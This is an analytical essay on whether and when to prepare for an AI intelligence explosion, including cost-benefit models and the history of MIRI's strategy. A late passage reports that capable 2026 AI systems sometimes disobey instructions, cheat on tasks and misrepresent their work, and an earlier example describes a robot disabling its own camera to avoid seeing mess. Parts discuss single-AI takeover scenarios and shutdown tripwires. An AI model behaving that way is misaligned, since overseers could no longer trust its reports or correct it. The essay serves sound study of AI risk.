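| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it looks better | Restrain or suppress it, or find other protection |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperation becomes possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Going it alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms |
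| Can a government suppress AI programmes at home or abroad? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can press ahead regardless |

RAND recommends spending money now on things that several of the strategies would need, including ways to see what AI systems and computing power exist at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, security agencies that can handle AI, and emergency plans. Joint development with China and a global halt, for example, would both need verification technology, and a government trying to deter foreign programmes would at least need to detect them. The technology would probably go unused under free-market acceleration, but only the money spent on it would be lost.

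This is a good reply to the weaker event-horizon claim, but it does not answer the literal one, because listing possible futures requires foreseeing something about them. RAND also states a goal, "humanity's survival with agency", which assumes that a future in which people survive and still make their own choices is better than one in which they don't. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but it is a judgment about the future beyond the event horizon.

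Keeping options open is also worthwhile only if people learn which one to use before it expires. In the worked example where r is 1.39, the tenfold speed-up comes about 17 months after full automation. Governments could easily take longer than that to negotiate a halt. Some unknowns may not be resolved in time, whatever the speed of AI progress. The only conclusive test of whether people can coexist with superintelligence may be to build it, and after a failed test the other strategies might no longer be available.

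Keeping one option open can also close another. A country that keeps developing AI to protect its lead gives up the chance to stop before anyone has built the dangerous systems. "Freedom of Action" is meant to secure American advantage as well as human survival, and a rival government could see the same preparations as a bid for dominance and speed up its own work. In another RAND report, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also aim to preserve long-term options, but they say their strategy is not meant to win the race. A preference for keeping options open does not settle which of the two strategies is right.

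It also doesn't settle many smaller choices. Suppose a laboratory finds a method that makes AI both easier to control and cheaper to build. Either publishing or withholding the method could remove options. The laboratory can't undo publication, but if it waits and the acceleration comes first, the method may appear too late for anyone to use it for control.

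## How a possible explosion becomes a priority now

The argument for acting now on an explosion that may never happen has four premises:

1. An intelligence explosion has a real chance of happening.
2. A great deal depends on how it goes.
3. People can do something that would make it go better.
4. They have to start before the explosion does, and before anyone can be sure that it is coming.

Someone can accept the first three claims and still do nothing this year. A town on a river that floods every few decades might believe that a flood is fairly likely, that it would ruin many homes, and that sandbags would help. If forecasters can reliably give three days' notice, the town has no reason to fill sandbags today. But if the protection is a levee that takes five years to build, a town with the same beliefs about the river would have to start before a flood is forecast.

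The premise that people can help may also be false, since a measure might backfire, and its backers might be unable to judge whether it would do more good than harm, a problem called complex cluelessness. Even if a measure would certainly help, there must also be a reason to take it now rather than later.

### A worked example

Suppose a measure costs c and would prevent a fraction f of the loss L from a badly handled explosion. The explosion has probability p. If it comes, there is a probability q of usable warning, meaning a sign clear and early enough for people to still carry out the whole measure.

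Acting now costs c whatever happens and saves fL if the explosion comes, so it is worth pfL − c on average. People who wait pay, and save anything, only if the explosion comes with warning, so waiting is worth pq(fL − c). Acting now is better when:

c(1 − pq) < p(1 − q)fL

The left-hand side is the extra cost of acting now instead of waiting, since people who wait take the measure only if they see an explosion coming. The right-hand side is the loss the measure would prevent in explosions that come without warning.

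The table gives the most it is worth paying now if L is 100 and the measure prevents 5% of it. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Chance of an explosion (p) | No warning (q = 0) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | Certain warning (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 0.45 | 0 |

With p at 0.2, raising the chance of warning from 50% to 90% cuts the answer from 0.56 to 0.12, about the same effect as making the explosion four times less likely. If warning is certain, it isn't worth spending anything in advance, however likely or terrible the explosion. The case for spending now therefore depends mostly on the timing premise, and two people who agree that an explosion is likely and that the stakes are huge can still disagree about whether to spend anything this year.

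The formula assumes that a late measure works as well as an early one. If a rushed version prevents only half as much, then with p at 0.2 and q at 0.9, the most worth paying now rises from 0.12 to 0.67. But if people can take the measure only once, and better knowledge would make a later version twice as effective, then with q at 0.5 waiting is better whatever the measure costs. So the decision depends both on whether people get a warning and on how well the measure would work by then.

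### How much warning there would be

Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) makes the best-known case for expecting no usable warning. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

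Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. For AGI, Yudkowsky expected many warning signs that people could dispute, but no equivalent of a fire alarm.

Yudkowsky also argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. These cases show that a breakthrough can feel as far off to an expert when it is two years away as when it is fifty years away. They don't show how often experts are taken by surprise,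 because Yudkowsky chose striking examples to make his point.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected much more warning. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so a doubling in four years would be obvious to everyone. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts found no convincing argument for a sudden large jump, though it treats the question as open.

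By 2026, Yudkowsky and Christiano each look partly right. Yudkowsky saw a significant chance that there would be little sign of AGI outside a secret project until the end. Instead, METR has studied Anthropic from the inside, and AI companies report on their own automation. This gradual build-up is closer to what Christiano described. But Yudkowsky was right that people would keep arguing about the warning signs. Patel and Erdil can see the same public evidence, yet their dates for broadly similar milestones are about ten years apart.

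Gradual progress can also be fast. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly lower than the one a millimetre before it. The post reports Tom Davidson's 2023 estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Those years would be disruptive. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that in a slow takeoff, AI causes massive economic and social change before the worst dangers arrive, so governments would have to deal with both.

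The value of q therefore depends on the preparation. A hospital could take a few weeks to train its staff to work through a computer failure, so even a fairly sudden takeoff would probably leave enough time. An international treaty might take five years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff could be too quick.

### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson agrees that AI will deserve a great deal of effort at some point. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he says that the time has not come. People will know more later, and resources saved now will have grown by then. At a 5% return, for example, money doubles in about 14 years. Hanson argues that people working on nuclear war or social media addiction in the year 1000 would have known too little to achieve anything.

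In *Foom justifies AI risk efforts now* (2017), Hanson makes an exception for a "foom", in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together within hours to months. He thinks it makes sense to work on safety early if that could happen soon and without notice. Otherwise, he expects law, competition, social norms and politics to keep AI ventures in check. They already do this fairly well with companies and governments, which are more powerful than any individual. He considers a foom unlikely because most innovation consists of many small advances. The speed of the best locomotives, for instance, rose fairly smoothly.

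A foom is much more extreme than an intelligence explosion, which could speed up a whole industry without any one team overtaking the world. So someone could expect an explosion and still agree with Hanson about waiting.

The internet forum post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* gives reasons to hurry even without a foom, and Hanson debated them with its readers. One reason is that property rights may not protect people from far more capable AIs, even if no single AI takes over. If true, this raises the stakes, but it doesn't show that work has to begin now.

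A better reply is that some work can't be rushed. Hanson held that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, not on the time. A commenter answered that fifty Einsteins would not have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast. If research on controlling AI is like that, a surge in funding after the warning would achieve less than steady work before it, as with the rushed measure in the worked example. Some of this research probably is like that, but money can speed up other parts, such as running more tests on more models.

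Hanson conceded in the same debate that a few people should work on any such problem early, to keep track of it and tell the rest. That argument would justify the foundation's two million dollars for tracking how far AI companies have automated their research. Waiting is reasonable only if someone is keeping track, because otherwise q is lower than it needs to be.

Hanson's case for waiting has also weakened. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he expected useful safety work to begin once there were concrete systems to study. Such systems now exist and write most of the code at Anthropic. By his own standard, waiting is hard to justify for any problem that researchers can study in these systems. His argument is still strong for problems that depend on designs nobody has seen.

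Yudkowsky argues that a serious plan to start later would include a schedule. If astronomers saw aliens coming who would land in thirty years, the schedule would list what to begin and when. Someone without one is probably just procrastinating. In the early days of his institute, Yudkowsky noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later, and a warning doesn't help if people respond to it by delaying again.

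*AGI is not a milestone* also challenges the timing premise more fundamentally, by rejecting the idea of a critical point in AI development after which people can no longer stay in control. If that is right, mistakes would be easier to correct afterwards, and waiting would do less harm.

### What people can leave to later AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold for technology to advance ten times as fast for ten years, allowing for duplicated research and for ideas getting harder to find. In the paper's cautious scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

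That scenario doesn't include a software feedback loop, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion doesn't depend on self-sustaining acceleration. The scenario's weak point is again the need for experiments. They expect much slower progress in drug development or particle physics than in mathematics, so a ten-million-fold increase in thinking might achieve far less than the model implies.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a century of technological progress in a decade by replaying the last century, starting in 1925, at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. People and institutions would not speed up along with the technology, so for them it would be like being awake for only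 an hour and forty minutes a day. A year's warning would have to cover ten years' worth of new problems.

One could reply that faster AI would also solve the problems. On this view, people need to prepare only for the problem of making superintelligence safe, and can leave everything else to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for drugs by hand has limited value now. But they give three kinds of reason why a problem may not be able to wait:

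- **It arrives too early.** A small group could use fairly capable AI to seize a country before there is any superintelligence to help stop them. Afterwards, the group would control the superintelligence.
- **The chance to solve it runs out.** Institutions take years to build, and early rules set precedents. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share.
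- **Early work changes the help itself.** If officials aren't allowed to use the best AI models, for instance, good advice may reach them too late.

Better forecasting might not help in the bargaining example, because the signs that an explosion is coming could also reveal who is ahead. It would then be too late to strike the bargain.

This test is better than asking only whether a problem is important, because it gives reasons to postpone some important work. But it depends on the order in which AI gains its abilities, and nobody can be sure that AI will be able to help someone seize power before it can help prevent that. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that little would be lost by much of the preparation if the explosion never comes. That is true of training experts, or of agreeing in advance on a trigger for further action, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers,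 but not of slowing the explosion down, which they also discuss.

### How much to spend

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used a standard economic model to put a figure on the effort. The main case makes these assumptions:

- If nobody does anything, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, at a single moment ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
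- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that US agencies use, and future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of its GDP every year for ten years to cut the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. The figure is large because people value their lives highly. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Jones estimates that the country gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%.

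The result varies a good deal with the assumptions. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount would be 5.9% of GDP. Jones also ran ten million simulations, in which the risk ranged from zero to 2% and the other uncertain figures varied too. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones is confident that the right amount is "way bigger" than present spending.

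The weakest assumption is about what the money achieves. There are no data on how much safer AI would become if a country spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, so Jones had to try a wide range of guesses. The estimate also covers any way that AI might kill everyone, including a person using it to design a virus, and not just an intelligence explosion.

Most importantly for the timing premise, the model leaves out the option of waiting. The country chooses how much to spend, learns nothing new for ten years, and then faces the risk. In the worked example's terms, q is zero. Jones therefore gives a strong reason to think the stakes justify spending large sums at some point, but anyone who expects good warning could accept the whole calculation and still spend much less this year.

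### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Critics, including the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, sometimes compare this kind of argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", or early signs that superintelligence was near.

The formula in the worked example shows why critics are worried, since anyone can make an unlikely explosion a priority by assuming a big enough loss. Suppose an explosion has only a one-in-a-million chance, but L is a hundred million instead of 100. With q at 0.5 and f still at 5%, the most worth paying now is 2.5, over four times the figure for an explosion with a 20% chance. Someone could use the same formula to support the opposite policy by assuming a big enough loss from a disaster that only superintelligence could prevent.

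One reply is that the chance isn't tiny. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, observes that Etzioni would probably not call it Pascal's wager if he thought the probability was higher. Even Erdil, who expects a longer wait than Patel does, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about one in five. Any single grant may still have only a tiny chance of changing the outcome, but that is common in safety work. A bridge inspector will probably never prevent a collapse, yet cities have good reason to pay for inspections.

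Another reply is to limit the stakes. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that giving great weight to everyone who might ever live would justify reducing the risk of catastrophe even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. A democratic government therefore can't base its policy on that argument. But they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's model is an example of such an analysis, since it counts only people alive now. In the model, a tiny risk doesn't automatically justify spending. If the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend would be zero.

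The charge therefore succeeds against people who put an explosion above every other concern simply because its stakes are almost unlimited, but it is much weaker against people who want to insure against a limited loss that has a substantial chance of happening.

### Thorstad's policy conclusions

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence could emerge so quickly that it would dominate the world before anyone could respond. Thorstad thinks the growth claims behind such an intelligence explosion are improbable, and draws policy conclusions from this. He welcomes newer arguments about AI risk that don't depend on an explosion, but says they have three difficulties to overcome.

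If AI advances more slowly, rivals and governments have more time to react, so it is harder to show that one system could take control. A less powerful AI might still cause financial disasters or misfire weapons, but it is harder to show that it could destroy humanity. If the danger is further away, the case for starting work today is weaker, because safety methods for present systems may be useless for later ones, just as methods for the rule-based "expert systems" of the past might be useless for today's AI. Later generations will also know more, have more money and, with luck, face fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

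The hurdles about control and destructive power are fair demands, and they concern the size of the stakes. The hurdle about urgency is close to Hanson's argument, and Thorstad's case against rapid growth is not enough to support it. AI has already come a long way, so it could improve at a steady pace, never explode, and still become dangerous within ten years.

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to hopeful forecasts. People who expect a singularity soon might pay to have their brains frozen or scanned so that later technology could revive them. People who expect slower progress have less reason to accept the cost and risk. Thorstad also considers "windfall clauses", which would commit AI companies to share any profits above a very high level. These would be among the most important policies in the world if an explosion were coming. Without one, he thinks they are still worthwhile but less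 urgent. The urgency may not fall as much as he suggests, though, because companies will agree more readily to share a windfall before they know which of them will receive it.

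## What the idea led early AI-risk workers to do

Before 2000, hardly anyone had spent money or a career on the intelligence explosion. That year, three people founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity whose whole purpose depended on such an explosion happening. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI's record up to 2016 is the closest thing there is to a test of letting the idea guide choices. Because MIRI is only one organization, it is often hard to tell whether a mistake came from the idea or from the people who held it.

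### The plan to bring it about

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he published *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which led to the institute. In it he proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. He set 2010 as the target and thought 2005 would be better. He was in a hurry because he considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He thought a superhuman mind would be the best protection, and that delay was therefore dangerous.

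The first version of the plan spread the work among many people. Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. Volunteers would develop the core as open-source software, and businesses would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, at first by helping to find bugs. Their profits would draw in more programmers, who would improve the AI further. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for the rest. He also told supporters to oppose or evade any regulation of AI, and thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China.

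He dropped most of this within months. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, and by September he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He now planned for a private research team to build the seed AI, because he had come to think it might need fewer resources. The idea of self-improvement makes this kind of decision tempting, because if a program can do most of the work of improving itself, a handful of people might be enough to start the process. The abandoned version looks better in 2026, when AI companies sell coding tools to other businesses and also use them to build their next models.

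The new plan produced little software. In 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language meant to help build the AI, but cancelled it in 2003.

### From building it to making it safe

The institute's official mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design a benevolent one, but Yudkowsky still wanted to proceed as fast as possible. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, published on the website for a book he later wrote with Nate Soares, he recalls spending several years as an "accelerationist".

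His 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* explains what changed. He had assumed that a superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong. In late 2002 he worked out what his 1997 AI proposals would really have done and concluded that they would have been fatal. He had once used clever arguments to justify the risk, such as that less careful projects would otherwise finish first. He now saw that the machine could kill everyone however good the arguments were. He decided to stop until he understood the problem, although admitting that he was not ready to write code lowered his status among people who wanted to build general AI.

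Yudkowsky reversed his policy while still believing in an intelligence explosion. In 2000, he saw a machine that would quickly become overwhelmingly powerful as the way to escape the dangers of nanotechnology. By 2003, he saw the same machine as a mortal danger because he had changed his mind about what goals it would have. His belief in an explosion was not enough to settle whether to hurry or stop.

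He did not conclude that people should avoid building such machines. In a later paper, the Singularity Institute argued that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. The institute therefore promoted AI whose benevolent motives would remain stable as it improved itself.

### One machine or a whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with Robin Hanson on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in book form. They disagreed less about the speed of change than about who would gain from it. Hanson guessed that a future economy might take between a week and a month to double, but he expected many firms to share in the growth. Yudkowsky expected a single AI, at first weak and unnoticed, to become able to take over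 the world, mostly through its own efforts.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He considered what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s, partly to become better at making tools. The team amazed computer professionals with a demonstration in 1968, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

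Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left the most important part, the human brain, unchanged, while an AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the thing that made the improvements. As evidence that the improvements need not shrink, he pointed to evolution. Human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains but far more powerful, and natural selection did not seem to need exponentially more time for each step. He admitted that this was only an analogy. It provides some evidence against steeply diminishing returns up to human intelligence, but very little evidence about what happens beyond that.

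They also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with different designs would store knowledge in what amounted to different languages, so each would have to learn almost everything for itself and one could get far ahead of the others. Hanson replied that academics neglect compatibility because they want to write papers, but companies have good reason to adopt common standards, which would let improvements spread.

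Yudkowsky even offered an argument that a takeoff would probably last less than a week or more than a century. A processor of that time could perform about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. Those numbers are close together on a logarithmic scale running from the shortest physically meaningful time to the age of the universe, so an explosion would be unlikely to last between a week and a century. He called this version "pretty naive", and he was right, because people know something about how long improvements take. An explosion that depended on a series of three-month training runs, for example, would fall within that range. In the same debate, he allowed that a two-year takeoff would still support his main argument.

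By 2026, the evidence favours Hanson on sharing. Several companies build similar systems with similar methods, and METR found faster progress across all developers, not just at Anthropic. One company could still pull ahead by keeping its best models to itself, but it would start only slightly ahead of or behind its rivals. Neither man foresaw how engineers would build these systems. Yudkowsky answered "emphatically not" when asked whether he was using neural networks, and he expected progress to come mostly from deep insights into the design of minds. Hanson rightly said that AI would have to inherit much of what humans already knew, but he admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, which is much closer to how companies now train neural networks on enormous amounts of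 text.

### What a sudden takeoff meant for the institute

If one AI could take over within weeks, its makers would get no second chance, and tests on the weak version would reveal little about the strong one. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a guarantee that an AI's values would survive a billion successive changes to its own code. He found testing inadequate because even tiny risks add up over that many changes. If each change had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the values, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did so. To keep the total risk down to 1%, each change would need to be about a hundred times safer. No practical number of tests could establish that, but a proof might.

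This reasoning led the institute to mathematics. In November 2012 it held the first of a series of workshops on logic and probability. But the work developed slowly. In 2013, thirteen years after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky said in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* that he still needed to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI".

The belief that a few brilliant people could decide the outcome also shaped recruitment. In 2003 Yudkowsky said he needed "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them with a book on rational thinking. The planned book probably became the long series of blog posts that he used to start the LessWrong forum in 2009. The forum then brought in many of the institute's visiting fellows.

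The institute relied heavily on a few rich donors. In the winter of 2005–2006, the investor Peter Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000. Five years later, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, did the same up to $125,000. Timelines also notes that several of the larger donors discovered the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The yearly Singularity Summits brought publicity, although their speakers often disagreed with the institute about the danger.

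The picture of a lone project also implied secrecy. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, rather than adopt his own values. Hanson warned that many people would still regard any attempt to build an all-powerful machine as an act of war against them. This is a serious drawback, and secrecy also gives up the outside criticism that might catch a fatal mistake.

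### The AI researchers' panel

AI researchers examined the idea in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni.

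*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. One group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning its attention to shorter-term problems. The panel wanted more work on privacy and on malicious software that could learn and reason, as well as better methods for checking how complex systems might behave. Some members also called for research to define "intelligence explosion" more clearly.

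The scepticism was reasonable given the slow progress, which AI researchers themselves found somewhat disappointing. The advice to reassure the public was less justified, because it is hard to be confident that something is unlikely while colleagues are still asking what it means. Selman said in later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that many AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

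Horvitz continued to pursue the subject. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the long-running study of that name back to the panel. In 2026 he and another panel member, Sheila McIlraith, joined Chan and colleagues in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Two members' views do not show what all 25 think now, but the change is hard to dismiss as outsiders' enthusiasm, since Horvitz had helped to report the profession's doubts.

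### Karnofsky's critique

The institute's toughest review came from a possible funder, GiveWell, a group that recommends charities. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) records that the group's followers had asked several times about donating to the institute. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute and raised three main objections to the institute's argument.

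One of Karnofsky's objections was that a "Friendly" superintelligence would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the proof that it was safe. The proof might contain an error, or the AI might correctly follow values that turned out to be terrible. Complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and correct their mistakes, and this plan allowed no tests.

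Karnofsky also objected that the institute ignored a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called such a system a tool, in contrast to an agent, which carries out the action it has chosen. He thought even very advanced AI could work as a tool, and could then help people work out how to build safe agents.

He also doubted that AI would arrive in one jump. He thought more limited systems would probably change the world first and might make any earlier theory of friendliness useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn had suggested developing "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved abnormally, but conceded that nobody knew when systems that needed them would arrive.

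Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the institute as an organization. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. It published little, and much of its activity had no obvious connection with AI. When Karnofsky (2011) asked what the institute was doing, the staff's answer included a plan for a panel of experts on topics such as diet.

The institute took the criticism well. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, had read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. He described a series of reforms in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky responded to the point about tools by arguing that calling a system a tool does not make the underlying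 mathematics much easier to get right, though he did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer.

Karnofsky was right about the jump, since limited AI systems have changed AI research well before anyone has built a superintelligence, and researchers can now study real failures. He was less right about tools. A systems administrator in the same discussion explained that once a program answers questions reliably, people give it the power to act because checking every answer is a nuisance. AI companies have since done much the same with coding assistants.

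The institute changed its organization more than its theory. It sold the Singularity Summit in December 2012, took its present name the next month, and announced in April 2013 that it would do less outreach and more mathematical research on Friendly AI. Karnofsky thought this research was the part of its programme most likely to be irrelevant.

### The case in writing

Karnofsky complained that the institute had never set out its argument properly, as Ben Goertzel had in 2010 in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. Goertzel had just stepped down as the institute's director of research. Three works tried to supply the missing argument.

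Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that an intelligence explosion could well follow, and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. They listed advantages machines would have over brains, such as being easy to copy and edit. They mainly recommended advancing safety research faster than AI's abilities. People can follow this advice without knowing when an explosion would happen, but only if they can tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable.

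Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) was more cautious than his posts from 2008. He identified the central question as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from using its gains to improve itself. He asked researchers to write down growth curves and rule out those that didn't fit the history of evolution, computer chips and chess programs. Economists studying r, the returns to research effort, are now doing something similar with data from AI research.

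Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached far more people than either. Besides giving his formula for takeoff, Bostrom argued that people had to solve the control problem before the first project succeeded in building superintelligence. He recommended funding strategy research and building a community able to do the work. Elon Musk praised the book in August 2014 and five months later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. But neural networks were also making rapid progress when the book appeared, so the book alone can't explain the new funding.

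### Leaving the explosion out

By 2016, some of the people most worried about AI had stopped citing the intelligence explosion to explain their concern. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016), discussed accidents a cleaning robot might cause. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or shut off its own camera so that it saw no mess. It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or apply lessons it learned in an office to a factory, where they were dangerous. Its owners might not have time to check all its work.

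Amodei and his co-authors wrote that discussing accidents didn't require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Amodei knew the older argument well, since he had joined the phone call that began Karnofsky's 2011 exchange with Tallinn. Leaving those scenarios out let researchers run experiments on existing systems, and people who thought an explosion was nonsense could still work on the problems. But this approach also made it easy to omit problems that appear only in very capable systems, which were the ones that had worried Yudkowsky most.

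Karnofsky made a similar change at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell. In 2016 he defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. The definition depends only on the size of the effect, so AI could qualify by slowly automating much of the economy, even if it never designed its successor or outdid people at everything. A funder could therefore treat AI as a priority without settling the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. That year the foundation also gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about its research.

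In a 2018 talk and a 2020 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that much of the classic case for AI risk in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work relied on a sudden jump, with one system becoming enormously powerful before anyone could learn from weaker ones. If progress is gradual, people will see smaller failures first and have reason to fix them.

Garfinkel also objected that these arguments treated an AI's abilities and goals as separate, as if engineers built a powerful mind and then inserted a goal. In practice, training shapes both together, and developers are unlikely to call a cleaning robot capable if it wrecks the house. The fact that most possible goals are dangerous also doesn't mean that engineers will produce a dangerous one. Most ways of assembling an aeroplane's parts produce something that can't fly, but engineers don't choose among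 them at random.

These objections greatly weaken the claim that disaster is the default outcome. They do not show that the danger is small, and Garfinkel still thought the problem deserved more work. Training has also not consistently improved obedience along with ability. Chan and colleagues report that the capable systems of 2026 sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work.

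### How the choices look in 2026

The decision to start early looks good. In 2000 the institute was already thinking about AI systems that improve AI systems, a process the largest companies now measure in their own laboratories. When the technology began to work, some people had already spent years thinking about how it could go wrong. The singularity framing deserves some of the credit, because a more modest forecast probably would not have persuaded anyone to begin so soon. However, this early attention helped inspire new AI companies, so its overall effect on safety is uncertain.

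The detailed picture of how an explosion would happen proved much less accurate. It had a small team writing a seed program by hand, in secret. The systems of 2026 instead come from companies with thousands of staff and enormous numbers of chips, and even their makers don't fully understand how the trained networks work. A proof about an AI's values is of little use if nobody can find those values in the system. The institute would have lost less if it had treated the lone seed AI as one possibility among several and put part of its effort into the others, including the neural networks that Yudkowsky rejected.

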